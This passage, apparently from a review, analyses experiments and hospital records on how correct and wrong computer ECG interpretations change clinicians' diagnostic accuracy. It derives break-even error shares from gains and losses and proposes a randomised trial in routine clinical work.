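Software can also highlight the parts of the tracing that support a diagnosis, with or without a written diagnosis, so that the reader can judge the evidence directly. In *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024), an interview study, some clinicians preferred highlighting because they were uneasy about software that gives a diagnosis without knowing the patient. But one of them worried that drawing attention to one thing meant "necessarily neglecting another area".

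Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me?*, had 23 physicians in Würzburg, Germany, read nine ECGs: three without support, three with marks and three with a written diagnosis. The experimenters told them the algorithm was very good but not perfect, although all of the support was correct. Average scores, with half credit for partly correct answers, were 56% without support, 66% with marks and 80% with the written diagnosis. Only the difference between the written diagnosis and no support was statistically significant.

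Eye tracking showed that the physicians spent 31% of their viewing time on the relevant parts of the tracing without support, 50% with marks and 32% with a written diagnosis. They scored far better with the written diagnosis than without support, although they spent about the same share of their time on the evidence. Some may have accepted the diagnosis without checking it more closely, which works well as long as the diagnosis is right. Many physicians found the marks distracting and hard to ignore. Misplaced marks might therefore do real harm, but the experiment included none.

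In a larger experiment, researchers registered their plan in advance and combined marks with delayed advice. The details come from *AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, a summary that the AI vendor OwnYourAI published without naming any authors. The conditions resemble those in Würzburg, so the same team may have run this experiment. Each of the 58 physicians worked under all five conditions. "Two-stage" means that the support appeared only after the physician had viewed the ECG alone.

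| Support | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 85 seconds |
| Diagnosis, immediate | 75% | 86 seconds |
| Diagnosis and marks, immediate | 76% | 101 seconds |
| Diagnosis, two-stage | 70% | 57 seconds |
| Diagnosis and marks, two-stage | 78% | 65 seconds |

Delaying the advice lowered accuracy by 5 points without marks and raised it by 2 points with them. Both differences are far smaller than the 16 points in Siena. Each physician here served as their own comparison, which strengthens the suspicion that the Siena groups were not alike. The shorter times with two-stage support are surprising because physicians had to look at the tracing before getting any help, but the times may leave out that first look.

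As in Würzburg, the support was always correct, so neither experiment can show whether a display protects readers from wrong advice. A physician who copied every diagnosis without looking at the tracing would have scored 100%, while one who checked carefully would have lost points for any disagreement. A display could therefore produce the best scores by making physicians less critical. Repeating the experiments with some wrong diagnoses and misplaced marks would show which displays help readers notice errors.

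*Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (Bauer, 2025) is a registered trial that could partly answer this question. About 130 physicians and medical students were to look for infarctions on ECGs, first without help and then, on further tracings, with an AI program's estimated probability of an infarction. A randomly chosen group would also see highlights on the tracing that explain the estimate. Data collection was due to end in December 2025, and the registry entry still had no results in February 2026.

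Random assignment makes the comparison between plain and highlighted estimates sound. How much the trial can show about errors depends on how often the program is wrong, which the registration does not state. A very accurate program would leave few wrong estimates to analyse, unless the experimenters deliberately chose tracings that it misreads. One of the main outcomes is how closely the participants' own probabilities match the program's. A closer match would be good on tracings that the program reads correctly and harmful on the rest, so the results for each group need to be reported separately. The trial also records whether participants would order another test or consult a colleague, which could show whether the highlights lead them to do either when the program is wrong.

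## When correct statements outweigh wrong ones

Highlights and explanations do not correct the software's errors, so a hospital that prints computer statements will print some wrong ones. Whether the statements make its doctors more accurate on average depends on the gain from a correct statement (G), the loss from a wrong one (L) and the error share (e), the proportion of statements that are wrong.

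In the Pittsburgh trial, G was 15.0 percentage points and L was 8.3. Suppose 20 of every 100 statements are wrong. The 80 correct ones produce 80 × 0.150 = 12 extra correct readings and the 20 wrong ones cost 20 × 0.083 = 1.7, for a net improvement of 10.3 readings per 100. For any error share,

net effect = (1 − e)G − eL

The net effect falls in a straight line, from +G for software that is never wrong to −L for software that is always wrong. It reaches zero where (1 − e)G equals eL. Solving for e gives the break-even error share:

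break-even e = G / (G + L)

For Pittsburgh this is 15.0/23.3, or 64%. On those figures, residents would do slightly better on average even with software that was wrong more often than right. This is possible because residents without help had misreported 47% of the findings that the software got right, so correct statements could prevent many errors. Also, many residents who accepted a wrong statement would have been wrong anyway.

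Three other ECG experiments measured both a gain and a loss. The Brno row averages the two groups of fellows.

| Readers | Gain | Loss | Break-even | Net effect at 4% wrong | At 20% wrong | At 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh residents | 15.0 | 8.3 | 64% | +14.1 | +10.3 | +3.3 |
| Brno fellows | 43.2 | 7.9 | 85% | +41.2 | +33.0 | +17.7 |
| Madrid doctors | 8.1 | 14.7 | 36% | +7.2 | +3.5 | −3.3 |
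| RESPECT paramedics | 3.0 | 5.7 | 35% | +2.7 | +1.3 | −1.3 |

The answer format probably inflated the Brno gain, but halving it would still leave a break-even point of 73%.

The results of all four experiments favour showing the statements when 20% of them are wrong, but the results differ when half are wrong. Half the messages in RESPECT were wrong, and Pilbery and colleagues report 1,424 correct readings out of 1,800 with messages and 1,448 out of 1,800 without, a fall of 1.3 percentage points. The formula had to reproduce this figure, so the match confirms only the arithmetic. Paramedics were right about 80% of the time with or without the messages, so reporting only this average would have wrongly suggested that the messages made no difference.

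### How firm the break-even points are

When wrong statements are rare, the net effect depends almost entirely on the gain from correct ones (G). If 4% of statements are wrong, misestimating G by one point changes the estimated net effect by 0.96 points, while misestimating L by one point changes it by 0.04.

RESPECT measured the loss fairly well but the gain poorly. A rough 95% interval for the gain, calculated from the paired answers, runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points. With the loss held at 5.7 points, the break-even error share could be from 8% to 49%. That range is too narrow because it ignores clustering. The adjusted results also allow for slight harm from correct messages, in which case the messages would not be worthwhile at any error share.

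In the Pittsburgh experiment, the estimated loss from wrong statements is less certain than the estimated gain from correct ones. The loss could plausibly be as large as 19 points, which would lower the break-even point from 64% to 44%. It is also possible that wrong statements did not reduce accuracy, in which case there is no break-even point.

The studies also use different units. The Pittsburgh figures are per finding, the RESPECT figures per yes-or-no answer and the Brno figures per whole diagnosis. The error share has to be in the same unit as the gain and loss. Suppose software is wrong on 10% of findings and each tracing has three findings. If the errors are independent, 27% of tracings will contain at least one. Using that 27% in a formula based on single findings would make the software look much worse than it is.

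The formula also doesn't account for findings that the printout omits. In Pittsburgh, 27% to 33% of the statements were apparently wrong, so the formula gives a net effect of 7.2 to 8.8 points. The actual improvement, which reflects the omitted findings too, was 6.5 points.

A more basic problem is that G and L will probably change with the error share. Doctors may trust a machine more when they seldom find it wrong. Better software also changes which tracings get correct statements and which get wrong ones. The remaining errors may be subtler, and the correct statements will include more of the tracings that doctors find hard, where help is most useful. The table's figures are therefore most reliable near the error share each trial used, which was about 30% in Pittsburgh and 50% in the other three. The 4% column is an extrapolation in every row.

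### Experiments with the machine's ordinary output

Some experimenters did not select wrong statements and simply showed readers what the machine printed. Their results offer a check on the extrapolation.

In *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation by accident and emergency senior house officers?* (Goodacre, Webster and Morris, 2001), ten junior emergency doctors read 50 tracings. The computer made two major errors (4%). The doctors made major errors in 46 of 250 readings with the computer's report (18.4%) and 56 of 250 without it (22.4%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

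The four-point improvement is close to the 2.7 points predicted from the RESPECT figures at this error share and far below the 14.1 predicted from the Pittsburgh figures. But the trial was small, and treating the readings as independent gives a rough interval from 3 points worse to 11 points better. That interval includes the RESPECT and Madrid predictions but not the other two.

The Pittsburgh prediction probably fails because it is in percentage points. A correct statement can only help a reader who would otherwise have been wrong, and Goodacre's doctors made major errors in 22% of their unaided readings, while the Pittsburgh residents got about half of their findings wrong. Comparing the share of errors that the statements removed seems better. Correct statements removed a net 32% of the residents' wrong answers. Removing 32% of the major errors in Goodacre's trial would have improved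 accuracy by about 7 points, which is well inside the interval. The share was 19% (27 of 142) in RESPECT, and the reports in Goodacre's trial removed 18% (10 of 56), though such a close match must be partly luck.

Goodacre's trial is almost useless for estimating the loss from wrong statements. The computer made major errors on two tracings, and with ten doctors, only about ten readings can have included a report containing such an error. Any trial that uses ordinary output from an accurate machine has this weakness, which is why other experimenters insert errors deliberately.

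*The impact of computer-assisted test interpretation on physician decision making* (Brailer, Kroch and Pauly, 1997) tested 22 cardiologists, who read 28% faster and came closer to an expert benchmark when they had the computer's interpretation. The move toward the benchmark is in the direction the formula predicts for software that is usually right, and it suggests that even specialists could benefit. The time saved is a separate benefit that the formula does not include. It is close to the 25% saving in Minnesota, and just as ambiguous.

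The much larger experiment by Kashou and colleagues found an improvement of 15.1 points (95% interval 14.3 to 16.0). Medical students improved most, by 19.9 points, and cardiology fellows least, by 10.9. Resident physicians improved by 14.4 and primary care physicians by 12.9. This ordering makes sense if people who make more errors without the computer's help have more to gain from it.

The size of the improvement is harder to accept. The net effect can't exceed the gain from correct statements, so on the Pittsburgh figures even flawless software could not have produced 15.1 points. The reports may have been more helpful than Pittsburgh's, but practice may also have contributed to the improvement, because the report always came second. Having 892 participants narrows the interval but would not remove a practice effect they all shared. Four of the 21 authors worked for GE HealthCare, which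 makes ECG machines, and Kashou had received research funding from the company. These ties don't justify dismissing the result, but they do make it worth repeating with the order counterbalanced.

### Whether the computer is right when the doctor is wrong

A program's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it can be to a particular reader. If the program misreads the same tracings as the doctor, its correct statements mostly repeat what the doctor already knew.

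Hakacova (2012), in *Computer-based rhythm diagnosis and its possible influence on nonexpert electrocardiogram readers*, compared computer and clinician readings of heart rhythm. Three clinicians without ECG expertise and two computer systems separately read 500 ECGs, and two senior experts provided the reference reading. Neither system was significantly more accurate than the clinicians. When a clinician was wrong, one system was right only 28% of the time and the other 25%.

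Those percentages mean that the possible benefit is small. Suppose the clinicians and the software each misread 15 of 100 tracings. If the software is right on 28% of the tracings the clinicians misread, it is right on about 4.2 of those 15. Because the two are equally accurate, the clinicians must also be right on about 4.2 of the 15 the software misreads. Clinicians who always knew when to follow the software would improve their accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points, while those who followed it every time would not improve.

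Real readers fall somewhere between the two. The Pittsburgh residents corrected 32% of their errors when the computer's statement was correct and lost 15% of their right answers when it was wrong. If Hakacova's clinicians had responded the same way, they would have gained 1.3 correct readings per 100 and lost 0.6, a net improvement of about 0.7 points. With the same error share of 15%, the table's Pittsburgh figures would give a net improvement of 11.5 points. The difference comes entirely from which tracings the clinicians and the software get wrong. The 0.7 is a calculation, not an observed result, because Hakacova's clinicians never saw the computer's diagnoses. But it shows how a program that helps a lot on a set of hard tracings could help very little in a clinic.

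### How often the software is wrong

Recent estimates of the error share range from a few percent to more than half, mostly because investigators define errors differently.

One of the highest overall error rates comes from Wrocław, Poland. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* covers 526 adults with heart or circulatory complaints, whose ECGs were all recorded on one model of machine. Specially trained medical students read each tracing, and two cardiologists checked their readings without seeing the computer's. Compared with these checked readings, the software misread 208 tracings, or 39.5%.

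With an error share of 39.5%, the formula gives a net effect of +5.8 points on the Pittsburgh figures, −0.4 on those from RESPECT and −0.9 on those from Madrid. The two negative results do not establish that the printouts do harm, because the 39.5% includes every tracing on which the software missed an abnormality or reported a false one, even if the only error concerned the heart's electrical axis. Of the 193 tracings whose errors the investigators classified, 112 had a missed abnormality and 111 had a false one, so at least 30 had both. If only false findings count, the error share drops to between 21% and 24%, and the net effect is positive on all the trials' figures.

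The percentages for separate diagnoses in the Wrocław paper are easy to misinterpret. Its discussion states that the device falsely reported signs of ischemia in 16% of patients, but this happened in 31 tracings, which is 16% of the 193 misread tracings and 6% of all patients.

The software also misread tracings more often in people 60 and over (46.4%) than in younger people (31.7%). The break-even points from RESPECT and Madrid lie between these two rates, so the same software could help physicians with younger patients and hinder them with older ones.

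Hospital records from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles give another kind of estimate of how often the computer is wrong. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* counted any difference in wording between the computer's report and the physician's final one. Physicians changed 42.2% of reports in 2011 and 2012 but only 18.4% in 2023. This measure can overstate the computer's errors, because a doctor may reword a correct report, and it can understate them, because it misses errors that the doctor accepts. The second problem matters a great deal here because the computer will appear more accurate when doctors defer to it more readily. Newer software probably explains much of the decline, as the investigators suggest, but less careful checking would also have lowered the percentage of reports changed.

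Error rates are lower when errors are defined more narrowly. NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital in New York, announced an older study in which 7.8% of the software's rhythm statements needed revision. That figure excludes patients with pacemakers. In the Swedish primary care records, 9% of the diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter were false, not counting cases the software missed.

The choice of tracings can even bring the error rate down to zero. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, an AI program correctly identified all eight types of ECG, while health professionals scored between 38% and 92% depending on the type. If there was one tracing of each type, as the counts suggest, the program's perfect score is still compatible with a true error rate as high as 37%.

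The rate also depends heavily on the statement. Among the Cedars-Sinai reports that physicians changed, they deleted "sinus rhythm", the normal rhythm, from 4.9% of those that contained it, "inferior infarct" from 32.0% and "anterior infarct" from 44.6%. These percentages would be lower across all reports, because the unchanged reports kept every term the computer had printed. The Wrocław paper cites an earlier study by Guglin and Thatai in which the software misread 206 of 2,072 tracings, about 10%. But of the 19 tracings on which it diagnosed an acute heart attack, 11 (58%) did not show one. With only 19 tracings, the true error rate for that diagnosis could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

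By contrast, *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application*, a 2023 study of another AI program, notes that data from several settings support trusting the software when it labels a tracing normal, and that false positives are the main concern.

In principle, a hospital could work out the net effect of each type of statement and stop printing only the types that are wrong too often. However, nobody has measured gains and losses separately for each type, and a doctor is unlikely to respond to "acute infarction" the same way as to "sinus rhythm".

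### When some errors do more harm

The formula gives every error the same weight, so overlooking a minor conduction delay and sending a heart attack patient home each count as one wrong reading.

*Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a study of 200 prehospital tracings, 100 of which showed a STEMI. The software raised no false alarms but missed 42 of the STEMIs. Suppose an ambulance service uses this software for 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have a STEMI, and its crews respond as in RESPECT, gaining 3.0 points from correct messages and losing 5.7 from wrong ones.

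| | Patients with a STEMI | Patients without one |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 290 | 9,500 |
| Software wrong | 210 | 0 |
| Crew errors prevented | 9 missed STEMIs | 285 false alarms |
| Crew errors caused | 12 missed STEMIs | 0 |
| Net change | 3 more missed STEMIs | 285 fewer false alarms |

The software is wrong for only 2.1% of patients, and crews make 282 fewer errors. The net effect is +2.8 points, a clear success by the formula. Yet crews miss slightly more heart attacks than they would without messages. Among patients with a STEMI, the error share is 42%, above the 35% at which RESPECT's gains and losses cancel out.

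The messages now do more good than harm only if a missed infarction is less than about 90 times as bad as a false alarm. The service should therefore keep them if the ratio is 20, but not if it is 100. Neither ratio is obviously unreasonable, since a false alarm can mean anything from a longer ambulance journey to an unnecessary invasive procedure.

The example depends on strong assumptions. RESPECT did not report separate results for false alarms and missed infarctions, so its average gain and loss may not apply to each. When the software missed a STEMI, its most common statements were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed", which should reassure a crew much less than "normal ECG" would. A slightly smaller loss would eliminate the three extra missed infarctions.

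Weighting by harm can also favour the computer. In the Swedish study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, 12 patients received anticoagulants they did not need after a false diagnosis. The other 899 diagnoses were correct. If doctors working alone would have missed 2% of those, the software helped them find 18 patients who might have needed protection against a stroke. The true figure is unknown because the records do not show how doctors would have read the tracings without the printout.

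Even perfect weights would leave out harm that does not show up in the readings, such as most of the extra urgent procedures that residents recommended in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*. Using treatment decisions in the formula instead would require measuring both the benefit of correct statements and the harm of wrong ones, and that trial included no correct statements.

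## How test conditions limit the results

The gains and losses in these calculations come from test sessions. At work, doctors see easier tracings and fewer machine errors, know something about the patient, and make decisions that have consequences. Some of these differences make the measured effects too large and others make them too small.

### Too many abnormal tracings

In Brno, 89 of the 100 tracings were abnormal, and every tracing in RESPECT showed a heart attack or something that resembled one. Ordinary practice involves a different mix of tracings and patients. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, the Swedish primary care study, software diagnosed one of these rhythms in about 8% of the patients who had an ECG. About half of the patients with a false diagnosis had come for a routine visit, and only 3% had come because of palpitations.

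Hard tracings increase the gain from correct computer statements, because readers make more errors that those statements can prevent. They also reduce the loss from wrong statements, because readers have fewer right answers to lose. In Pittsburgh, correct statements removed a net 32% of the residents' wrong answers, and wrong statements removed 15% of their right ones. If those percentages also applied to doctors who read 90% of tracings correctly without help, the gain would fall from 15.0 to 3.2 percentage points and the loss would rise from 8.3 to about 13. The break-even error share, meaning the share of wrong statements at which the gain and loss cancel out, would be about 20% instead of 64%.

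The real break-even point is probably higher than 20%, because a doctor who finds a tracing easy has good reason to reject a wrong statement about it. Still, the calculation suggests that hard tracings contributed a lot to the high break-even points in Pittsburgh and Brno.

A test full of abnormal tracings also leads readers to expect abnormalities. Someone who has just read ten abnormal ECGs will probably look closely at an eleventh labelled "normal ECG", while a doctor in a routine clinic has less reason to. Tests may therefore underestimate how often doctors overlook an abnormality that the software missed. This is a guess, since none of the experiments varied the share of normal tracings.

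### Why frequent errors make readers suspicious

Half of the computer statements were wrong in the Brno, Madrid and RESPECT experiments. In RESPECT, a "STEMI" message was as likely to appear on an ECG that only resembled a STEMI as on a real STEMI, so the messages carried no information. A paramedic who noticed this would have done best to ignore every message.

In clinical practice, it is often sensible to follow the software. Suppose a doctor is 75% sure that a tracing shows no STEMI (odds of 3 to 1), but the software prints "STEMI". If the software is right on 91% of tracings both with and without a STEMI (odds of about 10 to 1), and its errors are independent of the doctor's, a STEMI is more likely than not, and the doctor should side with the software. Doctors who reason this way will be right more often overall, but they will also accept more of the software's errors. If readers trust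 software less when it makes more errors, tests that include many wrong statements underestimate both the gain from a correct statement and the loss from a wrong one.

The cardiology editorial *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* (2025) similarly argues that more accurate systems may increase automation bias because they seem reliable.

These tests provide little evidence that readers became suspicious of the computer. The Brno fellows received no feedback, and a typical paramedic in RESPECT saw only about three wrong messages per session, so both groups had little chance to notice how often the computer was wrong. Wrong messages did less harm in RESPECT's second session than in its first. Growing suspicion could explain this, but so could chance or memory of the earlier reading.

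Patient records also don't clearly show that physicians are less careful when the computer is wrong less often. The Swedish paper summarises two hospital studies of false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. In a 2004 study by Bogun, 19% of the computer's diagnoses were wrong, and physicians left 24% of those errors uncorrected. The figures were 9% and 15% in Hwan Bae's later study, and 9% and 47% in Swedish primary care. Errors were rarer in both of these than in Bogun's study, but physicians left a larger share uncorrected only in the Swedish one. Bogun's 24% is itself uncertain, because the editorial reports that physicians left more than two thirds of the errors uncorrected in what seems to be the same study.

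### Wrong statements that are too easy or too hard to believe

Physicians will lose more accuracy in an experiment that uses very plausible invented errors than in one that uses absurd ones. Real software makes both kinds. In Sweden, extra heartbeats accounted for 53% of the software's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter. Extra heartbeats make the rhythm irregular and can fool people too. But 10% of the misread tracings had major interference, which a careful reader might notice, and 12 of the 27 false diagnoses of flutter were on tracings with a completely normal rhythm.

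Physicians also find some computer statements much less believable than others. Among the hospital reports that physicians changed in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, they deleted "suspect unspecified pacemaker failure" from 90% of the reports that contained it, but deleted "sinus rhythm" from only 4.9%. An experiment that used mostly statements as hard to believe as the pacemaker one would probably find little harm. It might also underestimate the benefit of correct statements, if a few implausible ones made readers distrust them.

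The invented errors in Brno caused a loss within the range that real machine errors caused in RESPECT, Pittsburgh and Madrid. There is therefore no sign of a large bias from using invented errors, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to rule out a bias.

### What the patient's history adds

The Brno fellows read tracings with no information about the patient. Other experimenters supplied some. For example, Hillson and colleagues used short patient descriptions, and Kashou and colleagues gave a clinical statement with every tracing.

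A patient's clinical history can strongly affect how doctors read an ECG. *The effect of clinical history on accuracy of electrocardiograph interpretation among doctors* (Cruz, Edwards and colleagues, 2012) tested 132 emergency doctors at four hospitals in Sydney. Each doctor had an hour to read 30 ECGs, three for each of ten diagnoses. Each ECG came with a history that suggested the correct diagnosis, a history that suggested a different one, or no history. The experimenters assigned the histories at random and did not tell the doctors the purpose of the study.

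A helpful history raised scores by 42% compared with no history, and a misleading one lowered them by 34%. Applying these relative changes to the scores that the statistical model predicted gives the following accuracies.

| History | Junior doctors | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 59% | 89% |
| None | 41% | 63% |
| Misleading | 27% | 41% |

The misleading histories lowered accuracy by an average of about 17 percentage points across all the doctors, more than wrong computer statements did in the Pittsburgh, Brno, Madrid or RESPECT experiments. However, Cruz and colleagues wrote the histories and acknowledge that this may have favoured the result. They also gave no credit to a doctor who listed the right diagnosis alongside another one.

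Software that reads only the tracing does not use the patient's history, so the history can serve as an independent check and may help a doctor reject a wrong statement that does not fit the patient. But a false "STEMI" is more believable when the patient has chest pain. Leaving out the history could therefore make the measured loss of accuracy too high or too low.

A helpful history would probably reduce the benefit of a correct computer statement, because it leaves fewer errors to prevent. In Sydney, helpful histories cut wrong answers from about 49% to 28%. If a correct statement removed 32% of the errors in each case, as in Pittsburgh, it would lower the share of wrong answers by 16 percentage points without a history and 9 points with a helpful one.

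Davies, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation*, cite research by Anh, Krishnan and Bogun in which physicians who reviewed ECGs afterwards accepted wrong computer statements more often than the first readers did. Davies and colleagues suggest that this may be because the reviewers did not have access to the patient or the history. If so, tests without a history overstate how much accuracy doctors at the bedside lose when the computer is wrong.

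In one eye-tracking experiment, 31 people read nine ECGs twice, once with a short history and once without. Only two were doctors, and most of the rest were technicians or students. Average accuracy was 64%, and the history made no significant difference overall (p = 0.72).

Davies and colleagues report that the history affected accuracy on one tracing, a left bundle branch block (p = 0.003), but the statistical test appears to be faulty. It should count only people who were right in one condition and wrong in the other. The published result for another tracing would require 33 such people, but only 31 took part. For two further tracings, the results exactly match a comparison of right answers with wrong ones (21 against 7 and 16 against 12), which does not measure the effect of the history. The low p-value may therefore reflect only that most participants recognised the left bundle branch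 block.

The evidence that the history influenced answers is better for a tracing with a right bundle branch block. The history given with that tracing described a recent long flight and stabbing chest pain, which suggest a blood clot in the lungs. Of the eleven answers that mentioned such a clot, ten came from participants who had seen the history. On all nine tracings, the history also changed how participants' eyes moved between small areas of the tracing, but not how they moved between leads.

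The value of a history also depends on the diagnosis. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, Viljoen, Millar and colleagues (2021) gave 176 medical students and residents in Cape Town a multiple-choice test on 25 ECGs, then immediately repeated it with a typical case history for each tracing. With the histories, residents' accuracy rose from 69% to 94% for pericarditis and from 54% to 83% for high blood potassium, but it hardly changed for an infarction at the front of the heart (96% without the history and 94% with it). Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the test with histories always came second.

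Madrid's doctors recognised pericarditis half as often when they saw a wrong computer statement. A typical case history might have protected some of them. But in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, the residents did hear a case history, and the false statement still tripled the share who recommended an urgent procedure for a patient with pericarditis. An experiment that varied both the history and the computer statement could show how much a history protects readers, but none of these experiments did.

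### Junior readers

Students, residents and cardiology fellows made up 58% of Kashou's 892 participants, and only 44 were primary care physicians. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* (2023) notes that few studies have tested senior emergency physicians. By contrast, the 104 physicians who finalised the reports at Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles averaged 24 years of postgraduate experience.

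Junior readers make more errors without help, so tests on them overstate how much experienced doctors gain from the computer's help. Whether these tests also overstate the loss from wrong statements is less clear. Cruz and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior doctors in the share of their score they lost when given a misleading history (p = 0.21), but most of the "senior" doctors were registrars, who are still training as specialists. Cruz and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a misleading history lowered accuracy by 5% for cardiologists and by up to 25% for residents. If cardiologists resist wrong computer statements as well as they resist misleading histories, experiments with residents overstate the loss for cardiologists.

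For some purposes, though, residents are the right people to test, because a junior doctor is often the first to read an ECG in an emergency department and a cardiologist may see it only after treatment has begun.

### Time pressure, consequences and being watched

A doctor in a hurry has more reason to rely on the computer's statement, which would increase both the benefit of correct statements and the harm from wrong ones. The Brno fellows had no time limit and RESPECT's paramedics had 60 seconds per tracing, yet wrong statements harmed the fellows' readings slightly more. The two groups also differed in their training, tracings and answer format, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of time pressure.

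In the Cedars-Sinai records, physicians changed 32.0% of the reports on ECGs recorded outside normal working hours and 30.4% of the others, so there is no sign that they deferred more to the computer on off-hours ECGs. This is a weak test, because a physician may review a night-time ECG the next morning, and patients who need one at night are probably sicker.

A doctor at work may check a tracing more carefully for fear of harming a patient, but may follow a printed warning for fear of blame. Doctors can also ask for help. In nine of the Swedish cases, the primary care doctor consulted a cardiologist, and the patient got the right diagnosis each time. Tests that forbid consultation therefore overstate how many errors reach patients. Even so, 12 Swedish patients received unnecessary anticoagulants. Five of them later got a correct diagnosis, and the records showed no major bleeding.

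People who know they are being tested probably read more carefully than usual, which would reduce both effects. They may also suspect planted errors, especially if a message appears on only some tracings. Cruz and colleagues could hide the purpose of their study more easily, because case histories are common in ECG exams.

Nobody supervised the paramedics in RESPECT, so they could have looked up answers or asked a colleague, which would have reduced the message's effect. Pilbery and colleagues think the 60-second limit made this unlikely.

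### Disputed reference readings

Experts often disagree about what an ECG shows. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* (2025), three physicians' first readings matched for only 71% of the tracings.

In a yes-or-no test, a mistaken reference reading makes readers who were helped by a correct message appear to have been misled, and vice versa. This brings the measured gain and loss closer together than the true ones. For example, if the reference was mistaken on 10% of RESPECT's tracings in each category, the true gain would be about 2.7 points instead of the measured 3.0, and the true loss about 6.0 instead of 5.7. These corrections are much smaller than the uncertainty due to chance.

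A bigger problem arises if the experts see the computer's statement before they decide, because they may defer to it too. They would then accept the subtlest machine errors as correct, and the experiment would test readers only on the more obvious ones, so the measured loss would probably be too small. According to the Swedish paper, two cardiologists in the Pittsburgh trial interpreted the ECGs and judged whether the computer was right. The paper does not state whether they read the tracings before seeing the statements.

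Cruz and colleagues used only tracings on which a cardiologist and a senior emergency physician agreed. This makes the scoring more reliable but excludes ambiguous tracings, on which readers may be easiest to influence. An experiment on computer statements that did the same would probably underestimate both how much correct statements help readers and how much wrong ones mislead them.

### Corrections in routine care

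Records of ordinary work avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but they include no readings made without the computer's statement. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians changed 31.3% of the computer's reports. The unchanged reports include correct ones, errors the physician would have made anyway, and errors the physician accepted because of the printout. Separating the correct reports from the errors requires a reference reading, and even that would not show which errors the printout caused.

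The physicians' habits also affect the figure. The investigators excluded physicians who changed more than 95% of their reports, and half of the remaining ECGs came from only eight physicians. Newer software cannot fully explain why changes became rarer over time, because physicians also changed a smaller share of the reports from one version of the program, version 22. In 2015 and 2016, version 22 produced 88% of the reports, and physicians changed 47.6% of all reports. In 2019 and 2020, it produced 65%, and they changed 21.7%. Physicians must therefore have changed at least 41% of version 22's reports in the earlier period and at most 33% in the later one. The physicians, their habits or the patients must have changed between the two periods.

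The Swedish study does have a reference reading. Doctors left 36 of the 89 false diagnoses uncorrected, but their own interpretation was recorded in only 77 cases. They therefore accepted 47% of the errors for which the outcome is known. The share for all 89 could be anywhere from 40% to 54%, depending on the other 12 cases.

The 47% figure is raw agreement with a wrong statement, which was 29% in RESPECT. How much the statement increased agreement depends on how often the same doctors would have made the same error from the tracings alone. If they would have made it 20% of the time, the statement raised agreement by 27 percentage points, but if they would have made it 40% of the time, the increase was only 7 points. The higher rate is plausible because the investigators note that several of the false diagnoses were hard to detect.

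### Clinicians who say they ignore the printout

*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 British clinicians, including emergency doctors, cardiologists and general practitioners. Most did not trust the computer's interpretation. One called it "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned in training to ignore it. A few read the electrocardiogram themselves first, then compared their reading with the computer's.

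If doctors ignored the printout, correct messages would not raise their accuracy and wrong ones would not lower it. The measured effects are above zero but small enough that most readers could be ignoring it. In RESPECT, paramedics read 77% of the tracings correctly when the wrong messages were hidden. If 7% of them had copied every message and the rest had ignored them all, wrong messages would have lowered accuracy by about 5.4 points, close to the 5.7 observed. The low correlation within participants suggests that the harm was spread more evenly than this, but the calculation shows that wrong messages can measurably lower average accuracy even when most readers distrust the printout.

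Clinicians may also be wrong about how much the printout influences them. Someone who reads the tracing first and then glances at the statement may think they ignored it, yet still change an uncertain answer. One junior doctor described being "terrified" when a printout reported a STEMI that the doctor could not see. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues report that less experienced doctors did not feel confident ignoring the computer. This fits the finding that a false statement changed residents' treatment choices more clearly than their readings.

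The interviews cannot establish how common any of this is, because the clinicians were a small convenience sample. Nobody measured how they responded to wrong statements. Before an experiment, researchers could ask participants how much they trust the software, then check whether those who claim to ignore it really do.

### A trial in ordinary clinical work

A better study would randomise when doctors see the computer's statement during normal work. For each new ECG, the hospital's system would either show it at once or hide it until the doctor had entered a first reading and an intended treatment. Doctors would use the same form in both conditions, so that the answer format could not distort the comparison as it probably did in Brno. Every doctor would see the statement before treating the patient.

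A panel of experts would then read the tracings without seeing the computer's statement or the doctor's answer. To save time, they could read all the tracings on which the doctor and the software disagreed but only a random sample of the rest. The analysis would weight that sample to represent all the tracings on which the two agreed. The sample is essential because it would catch errors that the doctor and the software shared.

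This design would use real patients and real machine errors at their usual rate. The doctors would know about the study, but they would probably think about it less after a few months. When the computer statement appeared after the doctor's own reading, the system would also record whether the doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The trial would need many ECGs, but collecting them is feasible. Detecting an 8-point loss takes about 560 readings with wrong statements in each condition, or at least 12,400 ECGs in total if 9% of statements are wrong. The 31 Swedish health centres recorded 15,799 ECGs in six months. Studying one type of error would take much longer. Only 89 of those ECGs had a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or flutter, so the same centres would need more than six years to collect enough.

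Suspected heart attacks are harder to include, since even a short delay in showing a correct warning could harm a patient. The hospital could show those warnings immediately and randomise only the other statements, but the trial could not then test how false STEMI alarms affect doctors. Every doctor would also see the computer statement before treating, so the trial could not compare the treatments patients received with and without it. Researchers would have to use the intended treatments that doctors entered with their first reading instead.
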